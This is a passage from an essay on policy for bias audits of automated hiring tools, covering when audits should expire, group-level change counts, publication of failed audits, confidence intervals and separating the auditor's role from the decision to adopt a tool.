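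Results should expire when the software changes, so that a vendor can't use an old model's audit to sell a new one. Vendors that update every week would object that they can't afford a full audit each time, and that requiring one would discourage them from fixing faults. Ragnedda and Ruiu would require a new assessment only after a material change or a serious incident. To decide whether a change is material, the vendor could run both versions on the same stored applications and count the decisions that differ. It would have to count them by group. If 40 out of 2,000 decisions change, that is only 2% overall, but if all 40 concern the 200 Black applicants, a fifth of the decisions about that group have changed.

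Passing a bias audit should not give a company immunity from discrimination claims, because a favourable average can hide adverse impact in a particular job. Some companies would test less without immunity, but courts can preserve part of the incentive by counting careful testing in a company's favour, as they can in California.

Companies should have to publish failed audits as well as clean ones, because selective publication makes the market look fairer than it is. To enforce this, auditors could register each audit before they begin, so that anyone could see which reports never appeared. Some companies would respond by commissioning fewer audits, or by testing privately and registering an audit only when they expected to pass. Private testing may lead a company to fix its tool, but the rule would still work best where audits are compulsory. The rule would also embarrass some vendors over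 gaps that are due to chance. Reports should therefore include confidence intervals, and vendors should get a few weeks to respond before publication, as the companies in *Gender Shades* did.

Finally, the auditor should report the findings, and someone else should decide whether to use the tool. An accountant who approves a company's accounts doesn't tell investors to buy its shares. Separating the two roles would stop managers from using an auditor's verdict that a system is "equitable" or "safe to use" to avoid responsibility for the decision. The person who decides would have to write down how well the tool works, how it compares with the current process, how large a gap is tolerable and why, and how people can appeal.

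A small employer may lack the expertise for this and want a yes or no. Lam and colleagues argue that readers need a definite outcome to act on. An auditor can give a definite answer to a narrow question, such as whether the ratio is above 0.8 for a particular job, without recommending that anyone use the tool. A bigger danger is that managers who have to sign for a new tool will reject good ones to avoid blame, while nobody has to sign for the biased process already in place. The organisation should therefore require the same written reasons from whoever decides to keep the old process.
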